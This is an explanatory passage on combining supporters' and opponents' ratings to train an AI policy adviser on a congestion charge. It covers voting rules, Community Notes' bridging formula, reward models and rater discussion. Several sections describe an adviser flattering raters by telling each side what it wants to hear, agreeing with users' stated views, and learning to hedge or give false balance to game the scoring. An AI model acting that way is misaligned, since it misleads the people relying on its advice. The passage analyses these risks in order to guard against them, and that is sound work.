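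Errors in both directions again cancelled out in the average. Individual predictions were still wrong by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The models' opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This is the most damaging result for simulated raters, because ranking comments by how convincing they are is much like choosing between two memos.

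Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models show motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants. They put ten models through four earlier experiments on political opinions, which had involved 8,558 people. In one, participants read arguments about oil drilling and learned where the parties stood. No model's pattern of support for the policies closely matched people's across the experiments. Models' judgments of argument strength matched people's moderately in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

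Most of these models had no assigned side, so the study is better evidence of a model's default behaviour than of its ability to play an opponent of the congestion charge. Further runs of one of the four experiments used demographic descriptions and gave similar results.

Simulated raters save less work than they appear to. To make them at all realistic, the developer must first ask real people for their views, which is most of the work of screening those people. She could still use simulated raters to find confusing questions before paying anyone to answer them.

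### From checkable claims to policy advice

Both experiments sorted judges by their beliefs about questions with known answers, and scored their verdicts against those answers. Carro and colleagues say they avoided polarised political subjects because these often have no right answer. A debate on such a subject might change people's minds without improving their judgement. If opponents of the congestion charge moved towards supporting it after a debate, a developer couldn't tell whether their judgement had improved.

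Knowing which side is wrong also changes the purpose of balancing. In the supersonic aircraft experiment, single judges who started with a true belief reached 70% accuracy after debate, while the balanced pool reached 58%. The researchers included judges who started with a false belief, despite the lower accuracy, to measure how often debate corrects a false belief and how often it undermines a true one. On the charge, a developer balances the pool because she doesn't know which side is right, which also means she can't calculate the pool's accuracy.

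People's attachment to their views differs too. Few participants can have cared much whether exascale computers exist, whereas a plumber who drives into the centre every day has money at stake in the charge. The COVID-19 claims were closer to a real dispute, but the sides started with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted how well she would judge a particular claim. A resident's position on the charge would predict her first reaction to a memo's recommendation much better.

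The advisers in both experiments also defended whichever answer the researchers assigned. A real policy adviser chooses what to recommend, and may choose what its audience wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four AI models moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They first recorded which answer each model favoured, then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

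An adviser that knew each rater's position might therefore recommend the charge to supporters and advise opponents against it. Everyone would give it high marks, and balancing the pool would not correct those marks. The developer can prevent this by hiding the raters' views from the adviser and having it write one memo for everyone.

Debate has a related weakness, because models in the same experiment argued more persuasively for answers they already favoured. The judge was another AI model, so people may react differently. But if the result holds for people, a debate between two copies of a model that favours congestion charges would bias both supporters and opponents towards the charge.

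## How should the two sides' ratings be combined, and what does each method reward?

Once supporters and opponents of the congestion charge have rated the adviser's answers, the developer has to turn their ratings into a single score for each answer. She could average the ratings, take the median, count votes or require both sides to approve. These methods can produce different winners from the same ratings, and an AI model trained on the scores learns to write the kind of answer that scores well under the chosen method.

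Suppose three supporters and three opponents of a proposed city charge each rate three answers. The committed answer recommends that the city adopt the charge. The exemption answer recommends a charge that night workers don't pay, which pleases one opponent because she works nights. The hedged answer lists the arguments on each side and recommends nothing.

| Answer | Supporters' marks | Opponents' marks |
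|---|---|---|
| Committed | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Exemption | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Hedged | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

### Five methods and three winners

In the vote, each rater votes for the answer she marked highest. An answer's bridging score is how many points above or below the overall average mark of 4.6 the Community Notes formula places it, after removing the effect of raters' views.

| Method | Committed | Exemption | Hedged | Winner |
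|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | Hedged |
| Median | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Exemption |
| Votes | 3 | 1 | 2 | Committed |
| Lower of the two sides' averages | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | Hedged |
| Bridging score | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Hedged |

The committed answer wins the vote although every opponent gave it a 2. It gets only half the votes, short of a majority, but head-to-head it ties the hedged answer 3–3 and beats the exemption 5–1. Votes record the order of a rater's preferences but not their strength, so the opponents' 2s hurt it no more than 4s would. An AI trained on votes would learn to please one side and ignore how strongly the other objects.

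The median favours the exemption because four of the six raters gave it a 6. It would be the same if the two opponents who gave the exemption a 1 had given it a 5. An AI trained on medians would learn to win over slightly more than half the pool, in this case by offering something to one opponent.

In a balanced pool, the median can also depend on a single person. The committed answer's median is 4.5, but it would rise to 7 if one opponent dropped out and fall to 2 if one supporter did.

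The hedged answer has a higher mean rating than the committed one because supporters rate the committed answer 2 points higher, but opponents rate it 3 points lower. If opponents had given the committed answer a 4, its mean would have been 5.5 and it would have won. The developer should average each side separately and then average the two results, so that a side doesn't count for less when more of its raters drop out.

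One careless or dishonest rater can also distort a mean. In *RoPoLL*, a study of panels of AI judges by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, a single corrupted judge can bias the plain average without limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, one rater in six can move it by at most 1.5 points, but that is enough to change the winner here. The paper proposes a robust average that resists such judges. Because half the marks in a counterbalanced pool are supposed to be far from the other half, the developer could use a robust average within each side and then combine the two.

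Taking the lower of the two sides' averages gives each side a near-veto. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a version called max-min agreement, which ranks statements by the share of people who agree in the group that agrees least. Using the lower average prevents a developer from mistaking one side's enthusiasm for general approval, but it also favours hedged answers much more strongly than the mean does.

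### The reward for saying nothing

Under the lower-side method, a memo that commits to a recommendation outranks a hedged one only if it is better by more than the number of points its critics take off for disagreement. Suppose the committed memo deserves 7, the hedged one deserves 6, and the prior-agreement effect adds 2 points to supporters' ratings of the committed memo and takes 2 off critics' ratings. The committed memo then gets 9 and 5, and the hedged one gets 6 from both sides. The mean ranks the better memo first, by 7 to 6, but the lower-side method ranks it second, by 5 to 6.

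The method can also reward false balance. In the earlier example, a memo that wrongly describes the experts as divided beats an accurate one by half a point on the mean and by 3 points on the lower side's average.

Stray and colleagues' data suggest that real raters would create a similar incentive. Their two-paragraph answer beat the one-sided ones by 0.08 with equal numbers of raters on each side, but by at least 0.20 when each answer was scored by the approval of whichever side liked it less.

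Hedging is honest when the evidence is evenly divided, but the city still has to decide whether to adopt the charge. The developer can reduce the incentive to hedge by requiring every memo to make a recommendation and comparing only memos that do. For two memos on opposite sides, the mean and the lower-side method produce the same gap. In the running example, the means are 6 and 7 and the lower averages are 4 and 5, so the better memo leads by one point under both methods. If their views shift supporters' ratings by 3 points and opponents' by only 1, both methods wrongly put the memo for the charge ahead by one point. The choice of method matters most when some answers avoid taking a side or offer a compromise.

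### How Community Notes separates viewpoint from merit

A bridging rule rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which uses X users' ratings to decide which notes to show under posts. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

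- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *i*ₙ is the credit that goes to the note itself.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The system chooses all these numbers from the ratings alone, so that its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the main cut-offs as a credit of at least 0.40 for "helpful" status and −0.08 or lower for "not helpful". Notes in between need more ratings. X shows only notes with "helpful" status to the public.

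Suppose 80 supporters of a congestion charge and 20 opponents rate two notes about it. All the supporters find note A helpful and none of the opponents do. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides. The plain average is 0.8 for both notes. To see what the formula does, set μ at 0.4, assume that all raters are equally generous, and put supporters at +1 on the viewpoint scale and opponents at −1:

| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Part due to viewpoint | Credit to the note |
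|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.0 = 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Note B just reaches the cut-off and note A falls far short. The real system also penalises large values, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty on the note's credit and the rater's generosity is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. The system therefore tends to attribute approval to shared views when the note's credit or the rater's generosity would explain the ratings about equally well.

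If the pool had contained 50 supporters and 50 opponents, the plain averages would have been 0.5 and 0.8, and subtracting 0.4 from each would have given the same credits. In a balanced and correctly labelled pool, the formula therefore ranks answers as the mean does, which is why both ranked the hedged answer first. The formula is more useful when the developer has no screener, when one side outnumbers the other, or when some raters are mislabelled.

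X's cut-off is much harder to meet than coming first. It requires a credit of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is like nearly 4 points on a ten-point scale. The hedged answer earned only 0.4 points, so X would have published none of the three answers. X also limits how far a note can be from the middle of the viewpoint scale.

### How often do both sides approve?

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. Only 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading ever reached helpful status. Raters agreed that 2.81% were unhelpful, and the other 85.22% stayed unresolved. The share reaching helpful status has not risen since, and is 10.85% in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which uses data up to June 2026.

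Disagreement only partly explains why notes go unresolved. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for approval. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) finds that ratings per note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of notes grew 1.59-fold. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) finds that notes on hard-to-check claims get fewer ratings, mainly because fewer people rate them helpful, not because more people object. A developer can avoid much of this shortage of ratings by paying raters and assigning them memos.

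Divisive subjects do worse even so. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes written in the same country from a month before the vote to a week after it:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

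By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status. Election notes may be less accurate on average, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the gap follows from the design. A true note can fail because one side doesn't want to see it. A city that published only the advice that passed such a test would publish plenty about uncontroversial matters and very little about whether to adopt the charge.

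X's system uses a single viewpoint scale, which its designers developed in the United States. To see whether one scale is enough elsewhere, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed. They then tested whether an author's position on the country's main political divide predicted on which side of zero the notes on that author's posts fell. Given two random authors whose notes fell on opposite sides, the prediction matched each to the correct side about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the scale reflected attitudes to elites and institutions as well as left and right. The single scale therefore seems to capture the main divide in countries with many parties too.

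Divides other than the main one may matter too. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula again with two viewpoint scales. One followed left and right, and the other, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of it. Adding the trust scale improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third scale added little. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those close to neutral on trust, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, since their credit was low in both versions of the model. But with one scale, the system can't record that people at one end of the trust scale found them helpful.

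Miller and colleagues describe an AI system that X's team tuned to write Community Notes that raters will approve under a bridging rule. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. One component predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful for addressing the post's claims without adding opinion, which would be useful in any adviser. Another predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note at all, and a third deletes notes that are doing badly. These last two save raters' time, but they also steer the system away from divisive posts. An AI adviser can't skip the city's question, so the same pressure would make it more likely to hedge.

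### What a reward model learns from mixed choices

Developers who train on choices instead of marks usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices, without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data "hidden context". A rater's side is hidden context if the developer doesn't record it.

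They proved that in these conditions the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

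Here are the Borda counts for the three answers about the charge:

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5 of 6 over the exemption, 3 of 6 over the hedge | 67% |
| Exemption | 1 of 6 over the committed answer, 4 of 6 over the hedge | 42% |
| Hedged | 3 of 6 over the committed answer, 2 of 6 over the exemption | 42% |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the committed answer a reward ln 2 (about 0.7) higher than the other two. But a reward model fitted to the marks by least squares would learn their mean and give the hedged answer the highest reward. So the same six people, with the same opinions, would train the AI to commit if the developer asked them to choose between answers and to hedge if she asked them for marks.

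The result also depends on which other answers are in the data. The committed and hedged answers tie when compared only with each other. Including the exemption breaks the tie in favor of the committed answer, because five raters prefer the committed answer to the exemption and only two prefer the hedged answer to it. A developer could change what the AI learns just by adding more drafts that resemble the exemption.

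Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. A few users need this information badly. Because each choice counts equally, training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. Balancing the pool by income would give low-income students half the choices, but would still count their urgent need the same as the other students' slight preference. Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always a fault, since giving extra influence to people with extreme views can also be dangerous.

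More data can't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use choices alone to recover the ranking by average benefit when the hidden context is unknown. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a rater whose favourite is the exemption can help it by ranking the committed answer last, even if she thinks it is second best.

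Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range, with a small loss of accuracy on harmless questions.

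Scoring an answer by its harshest plausible rating is much like taking the lower of the two sides' averages. This caution is sensible when one group of raters is looking for dangerous content, but on the congestion charge question it would again favour the hedged answer. A developer who has recorded each rater's side can more simply average the rewards fitted separately to each side, as described earlier.

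### Flattering one user at a time

None of these methods corrects for an adviser that infers each rater's view and tells her what she wants to hear. In the running example, an adviser that showed supporters the memo for the charge and opponents the memo against it would earn marks of 8 and 9. The mean would be 8.5 and the lower average 8, both higher than either memo could get if everyone read it. The median, the vote and the bridging formula would also favour this adviser.

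Hiding raters' views from the adviser, as suggested earlier, stops it from tailoring its answers to the raters, but it can still tailor them to later users who reveal their views. A resident who asks about the charge may mention that she drives a van into the centre every day. If the model has learned from other training data to agree with its users, it can then agree with her, and the developer won't see this in the balanced pool's scores. The developer needs to test for it separately by asking the same question as a van driver and as a bus passenger and checking whether the recommendation changes. The driver's answer can reasonably include more detail about delivery permits, but the advice on whether the city should adopt the charge shouldn't depend on who is asking.

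### Should raters see each other's marks?

All the methods so far combine marks that people gave on their own. The developer could instead combine marks that people revised after the two sides exchanged views.

*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) tested this with 2,400 Americans, half of them conservative and half liberal. Participants saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and predicted the amount of ice in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, but people could easily misread the end of the graph as a recovery. Everyone answered once and then had two chances to revise, and more accurate answers earned more money. Each mixed network had 20 conservatives and 20 liberals. Before revising, each person saw the average answer of the four people they were linked to. Control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

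Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that nearly 40% of conservatives and 26% of liberals at first got the direction of the trend wrong. After anonymous exchange, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals had it right. In the control groups, the share with the right answer rose by only 3.1 percentage points among conservatives and 4.7 among liberals.

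Conservatives no longer improved significantly more than conservatives who worked alone when the researchers put the Democratic and Republican logos at the bottom of the screen or showed the ideology of each person's contacts. Centola told Sloane that the logos eliminated the improvement. The supplementary results are less clear-cut, because liberals who saw their contacts' ideology still reduced their errors more than the control group did. A developer who lets raters exchange views should therefore hide their names, parties and sides.

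Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five conservative-only networks. By the end, 71.3% of these participants interpreted the trend correctly, compared with 88.3% of conservatives in the anonymous mixed networks. Liberals did about equally well in both kinds of network, so contact with the other side mainly helped the group that started out less accurate.

Groups don't always need to mix opposing views to become more accurate. In a 2019 experiment, Becker, Porter and Centola put people in groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and asked politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of others in their group. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. The two parties'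 answers also moved closer together, although nobody had seen the other side's answers. If Democrats and Republicans err in different directions but both learn something true from their own group, their answers will move closer to the truth and to each other.

Both experiments used questions with right answers and people who wanted to be accurate. In the sea-ice experiment, most people on each side had the trend right before the exchange, so the exchange spread a majority view that happened to be correct. On the congestion charge, raters may just adopt the more popular opinion. Even on questions with known answers, discussion did not improve the verdicts of Carro and colleagues' human judges, and combining separate votes produced the highest scores.

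How people share their judgments matters too. In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), people judged news stories and saw either others' probabilities or only their yes-or-no verdicts. Partisan differences shrank only among those who saw probabilities. A verdict doesn't show whether someone is 51% or 99% sure, so other people can't tell how much weight to give it.

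### What exchange costs

People who exchange views become more alike, which can improve each person's judgement while making the average worse. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive a simple relationship from the diversity prediction theorem:

change in average individual error = change in the group average's error + change in diversity

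As in the theorem, errors are squared. Suppose a memo deserves 6 and four raters give it 8, 8, 4 and 4. They then discuss it, and one especially persuasive supporter leads them all to settle on 6.5. Each rater is now closer to the correct rating, and the average individual error falls from 4 to 0.25. But diversity falls further, from 4 to 0, so the group average's error rises from 0 to 0.25 and the developer's score gets worse.

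Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published experiments and found that diversity fell in 90% of 2,236 trials. People who revised their answers usually improved, often even when the group average got worse. This helps a committee whose members will each make their own decisions, but a developer needs an accurate average, which improves only if the more accurate members have enough influence, but not too much. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) likewise find in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the result depends partly on how much influence is concentrated in a few people.

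Exchange also makes raters' errors correlated. Suppose 20 people give marks, each with a noise of 2 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a noise of 0.45 points. If all 20 join one discussion and their errors then have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the noise rises to 1.16, the same as for three independent raters. If they instead talk in five separate groups of four, with the same correlation within each group, the noise is 0.62, the same as for ten or eleven independent raters. The discussion has to remove enough error to make up for this loss.

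Small separate groups can achieve that on factual questions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the study of a live crowd that Stafford describes, 5,180 people first answered questions alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual ones. Each group could correct its members' mistakes without passing its own mistakes on to the others.

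For the congestion charge, the developer could put two supporters and two opponents in each group and collect private marks before and after they talk, as RAND/UCLA panels do. If she asked them to share the errors they had found but not their marks, each side could learn of mistakes the other had noticed, with less pressure on anyone to adopt the group's opinion of the charge.
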